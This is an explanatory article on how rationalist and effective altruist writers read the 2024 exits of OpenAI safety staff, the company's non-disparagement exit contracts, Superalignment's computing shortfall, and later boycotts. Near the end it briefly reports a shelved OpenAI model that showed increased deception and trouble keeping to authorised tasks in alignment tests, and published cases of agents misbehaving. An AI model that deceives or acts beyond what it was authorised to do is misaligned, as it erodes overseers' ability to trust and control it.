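# How rationalist and effective altruist writers interpreted the 2024 departures of OpenAI's safety staff

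## Who left OpenAI in 2024, and what the exit agreements said

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, says its mission is to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) that benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Some of its staff worked on the risk that such systems, or later ones far more capable than people, might escape human control and do enormous harm. Many of those staff left in 2024, including both leaders of the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Two overlapping online communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists, followed the departures closely and argued about them at length.

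The rationalist community is a loose network of writers and readers around LessWrong, a forum that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members care a lot about sound reasoning, and many think advanced AI could be catastrophic. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to find and do what helps others most. Many of its members consider AI risk one of the most important problems, and they discuss it on the EA Forum. The same people often post on both sites, and some of the staff who left OpenAI posted there too.

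The two communities learned most of what they knew about the departures from two writers. Zvi Mowshowitz is a rationalist blogger whose very long newsletters collect what others have posted on a subject and add his own, usually blunt, verdict. Kelsey Piper was then a reporter for Vox's Future Perfect section, which covers many of the causes effective altruists favour. According to the EA Forum's *Kelsey Piper* page, she founded Stanford Effective Altruism as a student and joined Vox in 2018.

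### From the failed firing to May 2024

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder, chief scientist and board member, voted for the firing and told Altman the news. Almost all the staff then threatened to quit. Within days Altman had his job back, and Sutskever had publicly expressed regret for his part and lost his board seat. Two other directors who had voted against Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, also left the board, and Lawfare observed that the safety-focused directors were the ones who lost their positions.

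Some of the staff who later left OpenAI may not have backed Altman. Gizmodo checked a copy of the staff letter supporting him, which had 702 signatures, and did not find Jan Leike, Leopold Aschenbrenner, William Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo or Cullen O'Keefe, all of whom had left by May 2024. They may have signed a later version, so a missing name is only weak evidence of that person's position.

Saunders was the first to leave, resigning on 15 February 2024 after three years at OpenAI, where he had come to manage a team of four who studied the inner workings of language models. In the notice he posted on LessWrong that spring, under the name William_S, he described his work but gave no reason for leaving. When a reader asked what had prompted the post, he replied "No comment." Under the EA Forum copy of the notice, one reader placed the resignation in a timeline between Altman's removal in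 November and a further step in his reinstatement in March, which suggested a connection without stating one. Months later, Saunders explained on a podcast that he had not wanted to end up working for the "Titanic of AI", as Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, in April, reportedly for leaking information. He gave his own account in June, and Mowshowitz set it out step by step in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner said that he had refused to sign the staff letter, had written a memo about what he saw as terrible security at the company, and had shared the memo with the board after a serious security incident. OpenAI reprimanded him for sharing it and then, by his account, looked for a reason to dismiss him and settled on a document that held nothing confidential. Mowshowitz warned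 that this was one side of the story. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told *The New York Times* that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his dismissal, and outsiders have no good way to decide between the two accounts.

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, hoping that the company would behave more responsibly as AGI came closer. He quit in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would, and told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". He also refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers, which turned out to matter more than his stated reasons for leaving.

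Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May, the day after OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation. He wrote that he was confident the company would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial", praised Altman and the other leaders by name, and said his next project meant a lot to him personally. Hetzner (2024) took this to suggest that safety was not his reason for leaving. Readers of *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a running log of events on LessWrong, were more skeptical of the statement and speculated about its timing, with no evidence beyond the dates. One thought he had served out six months' notice dating from the board fight, another thought he had stayed to see GPT-4o finished, and a third wondered whether OpenAI had timed the launch to draw attention away from his departure.

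Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, left within hours of him. His announcement said only "I resigned," and people read a lot into the lack of thanks. By then, The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* had counted seven departures from Vox's reporting, with O'Keefe and Pavel Izmailov completing the list. Five of the seven came from Superalignment, where about 25 people remained. Other tallies differ by a name or two, mostly because people disagreed over whether to include someone like O'Keefe, who worked on law and policy.

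### Leike's statement and the missing computing power

On 17 May Leike explained his departure in a series of posts on X. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" and that they had finally reached a breaking point. He wanted the company to put far more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring, effects on society, and alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend). He did not think OpenAI was on course to get these things right, and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research.

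Leike's statement was restrained. He named no executive, alleged no imminent danger, and ended by telling the remaining staff that he was counting on them. He complained about priorities and resources, and other people could check what he said about resources.

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, it promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is access to the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and researchers at such a company compete for it. Four days after Leike's posts, Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to that amount. It had an ordinary allocation, which the company reassessed every quarter. The team could request more, called "flex" compute, between reviews, but leadership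 routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

The promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a little at first and most of it in year four. The first reading would give the team four times as much as the second. The base was also fixed at what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the pledge would shrink as a share of the total as the company bought more chips. One could therefore argue, on a technicality, that OpenAI had not yet broken its word in May 2024, ten months in, but OpenAI did not make that argument. The company did not answer Kahn's questions, and it disbanded the team without saying how it would deliver the rest.

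Kahn's sources were anonymous and had a stake in the dispute, but there were several of them, and someone on the team gave *TechCrunch* a similar account. Kahn's sources disagreed about the timing. Five said the shortages grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever lost the standing he had used to argue for the team's share. One said the trouble had been there from the start, in which case the failed firing cannot explain all of it.

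Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike on 18 May. They thanked him and said the company had raised awareness of the risks of AGI, taken care over the release of GPT-4 and adopted a Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for dangerous abilities. They promised rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop", and said it would be fine if their safety bar delayed releases. Kahn read this as a turn towards testing models already in development and away from theoretical work on future ones, although the two men also said they would keep up safety research on different timescales. They did not mention the 20%. OpenAI had by then told the team's remaining members that it would move them to other groups, and John Schulman, another cofounder, took over responsibility for alignment.

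### How the exit agreement worked

Also on 17 May, Piper published the first of two Vox reports on a contract that largely explained why earlier leavers had said so little. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign it, and those who did could not criticise the company for the rest of their lives. They also could not acknowledge that the contract existed, Piper wrote in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog.

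OpenAI paid employees much of their compensation in "profit participation units", which entitle the holder to a share of future profits and which everyone treated as equity. For many employees, the units were worth more than their salary. The units vested over time, meaning that employees earned them by staying for a set period. At most companies, employees keep vested equity without further conditions.

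OpenAI's joining papers said that anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days, or the company would cancel their units, including vested ones. Piper found that hardly anyone gave this much thought. That is understandable, because a general release is normally a waiver of any legal claims the departing person has so far, and someone who read the papers closely and knew the term would have expected to sign one.

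The document OpenAI gave them when they left was much longer. OpenAI called it a general release but had added a non-disparagement clause, which forbids a person to criticise a company even on the basis of public information. Piper gave the example of a former employee who might breach the clause just by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest published paper is not very good. A confidentiality clause covered the release itself, so people who had signed could not explain their silence. OpenAI had also included terms on arbitration, on recruiting its staff and on "interference" with its business. Departing employees did not always get the 60 days. Some had a week to decide, and when one of them asked for more time to see a lawyer, OpenAI's side resisted before agreeing.

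OpenAI could also put pressure on leavers without cancelling their units. The units have no open market, so holders can sell them only at tender offers, occasional sales that OpenAI organises, and the company had kept the right to decide who could take part. A holder could keep every unit they had earned and never be able to sell one. Piper reported that when leavers challenged the threat of cancellation, OpenAI relied instead on its power to exclude them from these sales.

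The agreements were unusual because they made leavers promise silence to keep pay they had already earned. Some readers thought the terms sounded normal, and parts of them are, since companies often pay severance in return for a promise not to disparage them, and every AI developer needs its staff to keep technical secrets. But Piper found nothing similar to OpenAI's demand at the other leading AI labs, and among other large companies she found it only at TikTok. An employment lawyer in California told her that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual", a judgement that Business Insider repeated. The demand may also have been unenforceable, because a contract normally needs each side to give something, and OpenAI was giving leavers only what was already theirs. A leaver might even have satisfied the literal terms of the joining papers by submitting a plain waiver drafted by a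 lawyer. But few people with millions of dollars at stake want to test such arguments in court.

### How the terms came out

It seems that for years no departing employee refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. A person close to the company told Piper that they knew of no one who had refused before Kokotajlo.

Kokotajlo described what he had done in a LessWrong thread started by the user simeon_c. He was not completely free to speak, because he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined, but he had taken on no new ones when he left. He believed he was giving up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth, or around $2 million according to Time's *Daniel Kokotajlo*. He said he did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. It did allow him to say in public that OpenAI had asked for his silence, and other former employees then showed Piper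 their papers.

Altman responded on 18 May that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He conceded that the exit papers had contained a provision for clawbacks, called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company, and said "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He added that his staff had been fixing the paperwork for about a month and that any former employee who was worried could contact him. Sceptics on LessWrong quickly pointed out that a company never has to carry out a threat if everyone signs, so the fact that OpenAI had never clawed back equity proved very little.

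Piper's second report, on 22 May, used leaked documents to challenge the claim of ignorance. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that handled the equity. Several passages in those papers gave OpenAI wide power to take units back or block their sale. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, had signed a letter telling a departing employee that they had to sign the release to keep their units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the restrictive agreement itself, as Gizmodo also noted. OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February and begun updating its papers in April, but Piper had documents from 29 April that contained the old language.

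Altman's statement could be true in a narrow sense, since he could have signed the incorporation papers without reading every clause or knowing how his staff were using them. It is harder to believe that the company as a whole didn't know, because senior people had signed letters that spelled out the threat. Kwon apologised and took the blame for how long the problem had gone unnoticed.

The next day OpenAI began writing to former employees. It told them that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It would no longer enforce the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms, and it would drop non-disparagement from its standard exit papers. Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity. The letter made an exception for people whose agreements bound both sides, probably a few senior figures who had negotiated their own. It did not mention tender offers,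 so OpenAI could still use access to those sales as leverage over former employees until June, when CNBC reported that the company would let current and former staff sell on equal terms.

Ordinary confidentiality obligations remained in force. When Kokotajlo and others published an open letter in June asking for a right to warn the public about AI risks, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that they offered few specifics and suggested that the agreements they were still under might be one reason.

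### Those who spoke after the release

Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, gave notice on 14 May and announced it publicly the following week. She said she had resigned a few hours before hearing that Sutskever and Leike were leaving, and had decided independently. She shared their concerns and had others, including OpenAI's decision-making, its accountability, and the effects of its technology on inequality and the environment.

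Schulman held Leike's old role for under three months. In August he left for Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, saying that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He also said that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research. Brockman began a sabbatical at about the same time, and Fortune (2024) noted speculation on social media that Altman was driving people out. Schulman's statement does not support that theory. Later that month Kokotajlo estimated, in an interview with Fortune (2024), that nearly half of the staff who had once worked on the long-term risks of AI were gone. This was a former insider's estimate, not a company figure, but he had known the people concerned.

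Miles Brundage, the senior adviser for AGI readiness, left in October. He wanted to research and publish with fewer constraints, and he wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading lab, nor the world was ready for AGI. He thought OpenAI's leaders would probably agree. The company disbanded his team. Richard Ngo, who worked on governance, left in November. He had unanswered questions about the previous twelve months, which made it harder for him to trust that his work there would do good in the long run. He also wanted to work more openly and with more people. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage, announced her departure at the end of that month. The changes of the past year and the loss of so many colleagues had unsettled her, and with Brundage's team gone, she thought she could pursue the same mission better from outside.

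## What the resignations and the silence were taken to show

On 20 May 2024, three days after Leike's posts and Piper's first report, Mowshowitz combined the departures and the exit agreement into a case against the company in *OpenAI: Exodus*. He began with what employees gave up by leaving. OpenAI paid very well, and Leike wrote that he had joined because he thought it would be the best place in the world for his research. Few people give that up on a whim, so a resignation is a costly signal, or evidence that the person had a real reason to leave.

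Mowshowitz pointed to how many senior safety staff had left OpenAI despite the personal sacrifice. He granted that the resignations of Sutskever and Leike alone might have been fallout from the board fight, or that Sutskever might have had an exciting project and taken Leike with him, but he found the longer run of departures harder to explain away. He also cited OpenAI's unkept promise of computing power. He took its exit agreement as a sign that the company wanted to silence all criticism and might have something to hide. He concluded that OpenAI was unlikely to handle the creation and release of AGI responsibly.

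The jump from the resignations to that forecast is the weakest part of the argument. Giving up a lot to leave shows that someone had a strong reason, but not what the reason was. Some leavers also gave up much more than others. Those who signed the exit agreement kept their vested units, and well-known researchers could find good jobs elsewhere, as Schulman and Izmailov did at Anthropic. Aschenbrenner and Izmailov sent no signal by leaving, since OpenAI reportedly fired both over alleged leaks. Kokotajlo fits the argument best, because he was ready to give up his equity and said why he was leaving.

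Piper drew a narrower conclusion. In her newsletter she took the resignations as a sign that OpenAI's interest in safety work was changing, but she wrote mostly about accountability and the treatment of staff. OpenAI's leaders had talked at length about transparency and democratic input, and in her second report for Vox she asked how anyone could trust such a company if its own employees risked financial retribution for criticising it.

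The contracts and the signatures on them support that conclusion, regardless of why anyone resigned. It also left OpenAI a way to put things right. Piper called the release from the non-disparagement clauses "a huge step forward" and asked OpenAI to commit to never shutting critics out of share sales. Mowshowitz wanted much the same concessions, but he thought the hard work of rebuilding trust would only begin after them. OpenAI's concessions in May and June addressed much of Piper's complaint but little of Mowshowitz's, because a company can fix its contracts and still be careless with AGI.

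### How many left, and out of how many

Mowshowitz, like The Decoder, counted seven safety departures within about six months, but he included Ryan Lowe, a research manager who worked on alignment, instead of O'Keefe. He compared the seven with a Superalignment team of about 20, a size he took from an interview with Leike, and called the loss "rather a lot". But Kokotajlo worked on governance, and there is no evidence that Lowe was on the team. Without those two, the loss would be five out of 20, or a quarter of the team, rather than 35%. If about 25 people remained afterwards, as The Decoder reported, it was closer to a sixth, though losing both leaders was serious whatever the proportion.

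Mowshowitz also measured the departures by asking three chatbots, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Advanced, to name the ten people who had mattered most to OpenAI's work on the safety of future AI. On average, over 70% of those named had left, including everyone in the top five of each list. He commented, "Over 70% of the time is enemy action."

One reader objected that Mowshowitz had given no base rate, meaning the share of comparable people who leave anyway. The reader asked GPT-4o the same question about people who had advanced OpenAI's capabilities and found that 60% of them had left too, compared with 70% of the safety people. On a list of ten, that is a difference of one person. This slightly understated the gap, because by Mowshowitz's own account of who remained, eight of the ten safety people on GPT-4o's list had left, but a difference of two people is still too small to support much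 of a conclusion.

The lists are also weak evidence about the 2024 departures. All three chatbots named Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who had left years earlier and gone to Anthropic. Of the eight people on GPT-4o's safety list who had left OpenAI, only Sutskever, Leike and Lowe were among Mowshowitz's seven. Chatbots will probably name famous researchers, who get plenty of job offers. The older exits could still be part of a pattern. Jeffrey Ladish, whom Mowshowitz quoted, pointed out that OpenAI was now losing its second generation of safety leaders.

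Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the safety staff had gone is more useful because it covers a single group over a period of months. He told Goldman (2024), for *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety were left in August. Those who had gone by then included Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, two of the five people on the chatbots' lists who had still been at OpenAI in May. Kokotajlo said that nobody had coordinated the exits and that people were "sort of individually giving up". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate about risk.

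Even this figure has no comparison group. People outside safety were also leaving, including Chris Clark, the head of nonprofit and strategic initiatives, and Diane Yoon. Mowshowitz took such exits to mean that the trouble went beyond AI risk, but they could equally mean that turnover was high everywhere. The safety staff also left partly because of one another, so their fourteen departures are weaker evidence than fourteen independent decisions would be. According to a Bloomberg report that Mowshowitz cited, Sutskever's exit finally prompted Leike to leave, and Campbell gave the loss of Brundage's team as one reason for her departure.

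### What silence was worth

Before Piper's first report, outsiders didn't know why the departing staff said so little. Replying to Saunders's notice on LessWrong, one reader suggested that Saunders and the others might have left over ordinary office politics and had nothing interesting to leak. Another noticed that former staff kept declining to say whether they had signed a secrecy agreement, and inferred that they had signed one that forbade them to acknowledge it, which Piper soon confirmed.

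An example with invented numbers shows how gagging departing employees changes what an observer can infer from their silence. Suppose that 30 of 100 AI companies have a serious safety problem, and that one well-informed employee leaves each company. If leavers can speak freely, perhaps 18 of the 30 from the troubled companies speak up and 12 keep quiet, while 7 of the 70 from the sound companies air some other grievance and 63 keep quiet. Only 12 of the 75 silent leavers then come from troubled companies, so an observer who learns that a leaver has stayed silent should lower the chance of a serious problem from 30% to 16%. Now suppose that every company gags its leavers, and that 28 of the 30 and 68 of the 70 keep quiet. The chance is then 28 in 96, or about 29%, so the observer learns almost nothing from the silence.

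The gag itself is also evidence of a serious problem. Suppose 6 of the 30 troubled companies would gag departing staff, compared with 7 of the 70 sound ones. Learning that a company does this then raises the chance that it has a serious problem from 30% to 6 in 13, or 46%, before considering whether the staff speak or what they say.

The strength of the actual gag clause as evidence against OpenAI depends on how often a sound company would use one. Mowshowitz asked around and came to believe that such clauses were rare, and that lawyers would not include them unless the client had chosen that kind of lawyer. If so, the contract reflects on OpenAI's leaders. But a company can be ruthless about its reputation without having a dangerous secret, and the contract is much better evidence of ruthlessness than of a secret.

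Some people thought they could infer something from the leavers' silence, even though contracts restricted what they could say. They argued that anyone who believed OpenAI was about to destroy humanity would surely have broken the contract, because money and lawsuits would hardly matter by comparison. Mowshowitz accepted this for a specific and imminent danger, unless the leavers thought that speaking would do no good. One of his readers took some comfort from the argument, since it made the shortest timelines to catastrophe less likely. But Mowshowitz worried mainly that OpenAI would handle AGI badly at some uncertain later date. Someone with that worry has no obvious moment to speak out and loses a lot by doing so early. The argument therefore rules out the most dramatic stories about what the leavers had seen, but it doesn't reduce his main worry.

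Sutskever's warm farewell is harder to discount, because a non-disparagement clause forbids criticism but does not require praise. In the comments on *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, one reader said it would reflect badly on Sutskever to write that he believed OpenAI was on course to build safe AGI if he did not. He may have wanted to part on good terms, but his statement is still some evidence of what he believed.

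### The canary statements

After OpenAI promised to release former staff from the non-disparagement clause, few of them announced that they were free, so it was unclear who was still bound. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (aysja, 30 May 2024) proposed a way to find out, modelled on the "warrant canary". This is a statement some companies publish saying that they have never received a secret government order to hand over customers' data. If an order arrives, they take the statement down, and the public can infer what happened. Under the proposal, former employees who were free of the clause would say so, which would make the silence of the others more conspicuous.

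The post listed over 500 people who might have signed, and only five of them had publicly reported being released. Several people on the list had moved into AI policy or testing AI models for danger, including Paul Christiano at the US AI Safety Institute and Jade Leung at its British counterpart. aysja thought it was hard to trust people to evaluate or regulate AI if they might be secretly bound not to criticise a leading developer.

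The replies suggested that the tally of five did not reliably show how many people remained gagged. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Piper wrote that about half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the release had since told her they were free, as had many others. She was not surprised that most people who received OpenAI's email had made no public comment. One former employee explained that his email lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, so he had asked the company for permission before saying anything. Piper counted Sutskever among the few whose agreements bound both sides and so stayed in force, and she thought the OpenAI staff who had left to lead Anthropic were probably in the same position.

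Beth Barnes had signed the agreement and now headed research at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. She doubted that the clause was the main reason people stayed silent. She blamed ordinary confidentiality, which covers whatever people see at work, and the companies' informal power to make life harder for critics or their former colleagues. She also thought researchers wanted to look like neutral experts. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, said some signers might never have noticed the clause. He disclosed that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

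These replies make silence weaker evidence either way. If people have several other reasons to keep quiet, their silence before May 2024 was never very reassuring, and their silence after the release doesn't show that OpenAI was still keeping them quiet. aysja's point about public officials still holds, because the public needs to know about a conflict of interest whether or not it changed anyone's behaviour.

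### Safety-washing, a lost power struggle or ordinary business

People who agreed that OpenAI had neglected safety still disagreed about why. One reader of the running log on LessWrong responded to the resignations with "That's good news." This reader thought the Superalignment team's work had been safety-washing, meaning that it served mainly to improve OpenAI's reputation. In the reader's view, the team's members had never had the power to change OpenAI's direction, so their leaving made the world no more dangerous and exposed the pretence. The reader pointed to OpenAI's eager commercialisation of its models and its reported plans for a vast expansion of chip production.

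Another reader thought OpenAI had been split into factions. Sutskever, Leike and their allies sincerely wanted the Superalignment team, and Altman's side wanted it too, tolerated it, or agreed to it for the publicity. The reader argued that a company interested only in publicity would have spent its money on marketing and lobbying, since most policymakers had never heard of Superalignment, and would hardly have published good but obscure research on AI governance. On this account, the safety faction lost power, and things might have gone differently if the board had won in November 2023.

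The first reader replied that if the commercial faction could drive out the other whenever it liked, one might as well call the whole effort safety-washing. But the two accounts predict different timing for the team's shortage of computing power. It should have existed from the start if the effort was always a sham, but begun or grown much worse after the fight if a faction lost one. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023. That slightly favours the factional account, but half a dozen anonymous people could easily misjudge when a gradual change began.

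The shortage may also have had a more ordinary cause. One commenter on the log recalled reports that OpenAI had run very short of computing power in 2023, so a promise that sounded good in July might have become hard to keep. Platformer compared OpenAI with Meta, Google and Twitter, which had also hired idealistic people to build safeguards and later lost interest in paying for them. Arthur Breitman, whom Mowshowitz quoted, thought outsiders' best guess was a shift in culture and priorities that left some teams without staff or chips, which he still considered bad.

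Mowshowitz rejected the idea that OpenAI lacked the resources, because it could raise almost any amount of money. He thought a clash of cultures or a political fight explained the facts better. But chips take time to obtain even with enough money, and a company with plenty of both must still decide which team gets them. Ordinary business priorities are also compatible with a lost power struggle, because a faction that wants computing power for products can usually win the argument more easily once the products sell.

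Sutskever's new project is a weaker explanation for the departures. He went on to found Safe Superintelligence, a company meant to build safe AI far more capable than people, free of commercial pressure. He could have been both drawn to the project and unhappy with OpenAI. The project also doesn't explain the departures of Leike, who described a long disagreement over priorities, or of Kokotajlo and Saunders, who had left before him.

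The pseudonymous writer Gwern was more interested in how the exits would affect OpenAI's research. In *Is OpenAI OK?* he argued that safety researchers had produced some of the techniques that made chatbots useful, so a company that drove them out was sacrificing its future progress. He expected rising revenue to hide the damage for years. OpenAI was still one of the leading developers in late 2026, which counts against his forecast, although a prediction of slow, hidden decline is hard to refute.

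### Whether they left in protest

In January 2025, a LessWrong discussion about what ten worried employees could achieve inside a careless AI company turned to why people had left such companies. One participant, who had talked to many people who had left, would not usually describe their departures as protests. According to this participant, most had found the work very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere, and most had not directly criticised their old employer. Another participant thought that only one or two safety staff had left a leading lab in protest at its safety policies.

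A third participant counted about six people who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk when announcing their exits, including Kokotajlo, Saunders, Ngo, Brundage and Steven Adler, another safety researcher. He conceded that they might not have quit to protest, but said they had certainly used their leaving to protest. The sceptic answered that neither Brundage nor Ngo had given safety policies as a reason. Ngo's resignation message, quoted in Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, supports either reading. He wrote that he had come to see how much harder it was to contribute to the "go well" part of making AGI go well.

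A former OpenAI employee, apparently Ngo himself, then drew a distinction that neither side had made. He said that untrustworthy leadership was a significant factor in his leaving, but bad safety policies were not. He thought it was very hard to know which policies to adopt, and that many of the ones he and other safety people had pushed for were mostly a performance. He wished OpenAI had better security, but said that if this had been his reason for leaving, he would first have checked what measures the company already had and raised specific objections.

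Others also expressed distrust of OpenAI's leaders. Toner, the former director, said that Altman had misled the board "on multiple occasions" about safety processes, Fortune reported. Kokotajlo told Goldman that Altman and Brockman seemed to have been "consolidating power" after the board fight, though he admitted that he couldn't see what happened behind the scenes. Resignations prompted by distrust of leaders are good evidence for Piper's point that OpenAI had not earned the trust it asked for. They support Mowshowitz's forecast only if one also assumes that untrustworthy leaders will handle dangerous technology badly. That assumption is reasonable, but the resignations do not establish it.

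### OpenAI's conduct since then

Later events have only partly tested the forecast. In June 2025 two nonprofit watchdogs published "The OpenAI Files", a collection of complaints about the company's governance, leadership and safety culture. Nolan (2025) reported that they had drawn on legal documents, press coverage and insider accounts. Because it compiles these sources, the collection is a convenient record of the case against OpenAI but falls well short of a second, independent case.

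More direct evidence came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it had shown more deception and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised. Altman and Brockman had said in May 2024 that it would be fine if their safety bar delayed releases. That it did so here counts against Mowshowitz, who expected OpenAI to put other things first. Yet OpenAI had come within weeks of releasing a model with these faults, which fits Leike's warning that the company was not on course to solve such problems.

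By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had misbehaved. Most dated from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The incidents support the pessimists, but the decision to publish them fits less well with Mowshowitz's picture of a company determined to hide bad news. Still, the number of published cases cannot show how many OpenAI withheld.

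None of this shows whether the departures made OpenAI less safe, or whether the people who left were right about its leaders. By 2026 the models were far more capable than those of 2024, and they might have misbehaved just as often if Leike's team had stayed and received its full share of computing power. OpenAI may have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because its leaders had always cared about safety, or because two years of public criticism had made a bad release too damaging.

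## Calls to boycott OpenAI and to stop working there

After May 2024, someone who no longer trusted OpenAI could stop buying its products, refuse to work there, or stop advertising its jobs. People called all three boycotts, and often argued for one with reasons that suited another. Customers who cancel reduce the company's revenue and may embarrass it into changing. Researchers who turn down a job deprive it of their skills, and may also protect their own judgement. An organisation that stops listing OpenAI's vacancies no longer steers people towards the company or lends it credibility, although anyone can still apply directly.

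### Cancelling ChatGPT

On 20 May, adekcz (2024) urged EA Forum readers in *Cancelling GPT subscription* to stop paying for ChatGPT. adekcz thought it very unlikely that anyone's $20 a month would lead to unsafe AGI, but the possible harm was so vast that even a tiny chance of contributing to it mattered. By that logic, paying OpenAI might be "by far the most horrific act" that many effective altruists regularly committed.

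Such high stakes also raise the expected value of the alternatives, which weakens this argument. A $20 donation to safety research also has a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe, and so does an hour that ChatGPT saves a safety researcher. One commenter said the tool greatly increased their team's productivity and suggested that subscribers donate to AI safety to offset the fee. adekcz replied that this was like an animal welfare activist eating factory-farmed meat because the time saved went to helping animals. By then, adekcz had subscribed to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, instead.

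Peter McCluskey, a rationalist blogger, cancelled his OpenAI subscription in June. He objected to the threats against departing employees' equity and to what he saw as Altman's pattern of lying about important topics. He doubted that a subscription boycott would get enough attention to influence OpenAI, so he hoped instead to discourage competent researchers from joining unless the company clearly reformed, for example by firing Altman. He thought that if a few good researchers stayed away, OpenAI might be a distant third in five years rather than the leader. He added that researchers had a selfish reason to hesitate, because equity is worth much less if the company may not treat its holders fairly. He was comfortable paying Anthropic, and he encouraged good researchers to work at Google DeepMind.

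Most of the replies on LessWrong were about the $20 monthly fee for ChatGPT. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website that scored AI companies on safety, thought a boycott would usually hurt the user more than OpenAI. He said he would happily push a button that gave OpenAI $20 if it also gave $1 to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on AI safety. He did not defend this view, which implies that $1 for the fund does at least as much good as $20 for OpenAI does harm. By that estimate, someone paying $240 a year for ChatGPT could cancel out the harm by donating $12 to the fund.

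By the same valuation, cancelling seems to matter little compared with donating. If each dollar paid to OpenAI does one unit of harm, cancelling a $20 subscription prevents 20 units, while giving that $20 to the fund does at least 400 units of good. The boycott accounts for less than 5% of the total benefit. Anyone who gets more than $21 a month of value from ChatGPT would do better to keep it and donate $1 a month than to cancel and donate nothing.

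Commenters on adekcz's post had already questioned both sides of that ratio. One doubted that small donations to AI safety did so much good, because a large foundation already funded the strongest projects and the field seemed to need people more than money. The other objection was that a subscription helps OpenAI by more than $20, since paying customers show investors that chatbots can make money. If every dollar of revenue let OpenAI raise ten more, the $1 donation would have to outweigh $220. Nobody in either discussion had good estimates of these effects, so Stein-Perlman's ratio is best read as a demand that boycotters compare costs and benefits at all. In mid-2024 the comparison was easy for many of them because GPT-4o was free, several commenters found Claude as good or better, and Stein-Perlman agreed that OpenAI's chatbot was not obviously the best.

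Another reader of McCluskey's post wanted a large, coordinated boycott with a fixed end, perhaps after a month. A well-known person or organisation would lead it and publish specific grievances. A temporary boycott would be easier for participants than giving up the product for good, and the reader thought the signal would matter far more than the lost revenue. It would also give OpenAI something definite to respond to, unlike scattered cancellations.

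Another LessWrong post, *OpenAI Boycott Revisit*, proposed a petition to gather commitments to a boycott until they reached a critical mass. It cited an estimate by the research firm FutureSearch that most of OpenAI's revenue came from individuals paying $20 a month, and listed recent boycotts that had changed corporate policy. The revenue estimate supports the case because it means ordinary users had some collective leverage. The list is much weaker support, because a few successes a year could be most of the boycotts attempted or a very small share of them.

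### QuitGPT

A mass boycott began only in early 2026, and its grievances were mainly political. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, activists started QuitGPT after public records showed that Greg Brockman and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Donald Trump. They also objected that US immigration enforcement screened job applicants' résumés with a tool built on an OpenAI model. About 17,000 people had pledged to cancel at that stage, but the campaign grew much larger when OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks after Anthropic had refused similar access. OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) reported that over 1.5 million people were involved.

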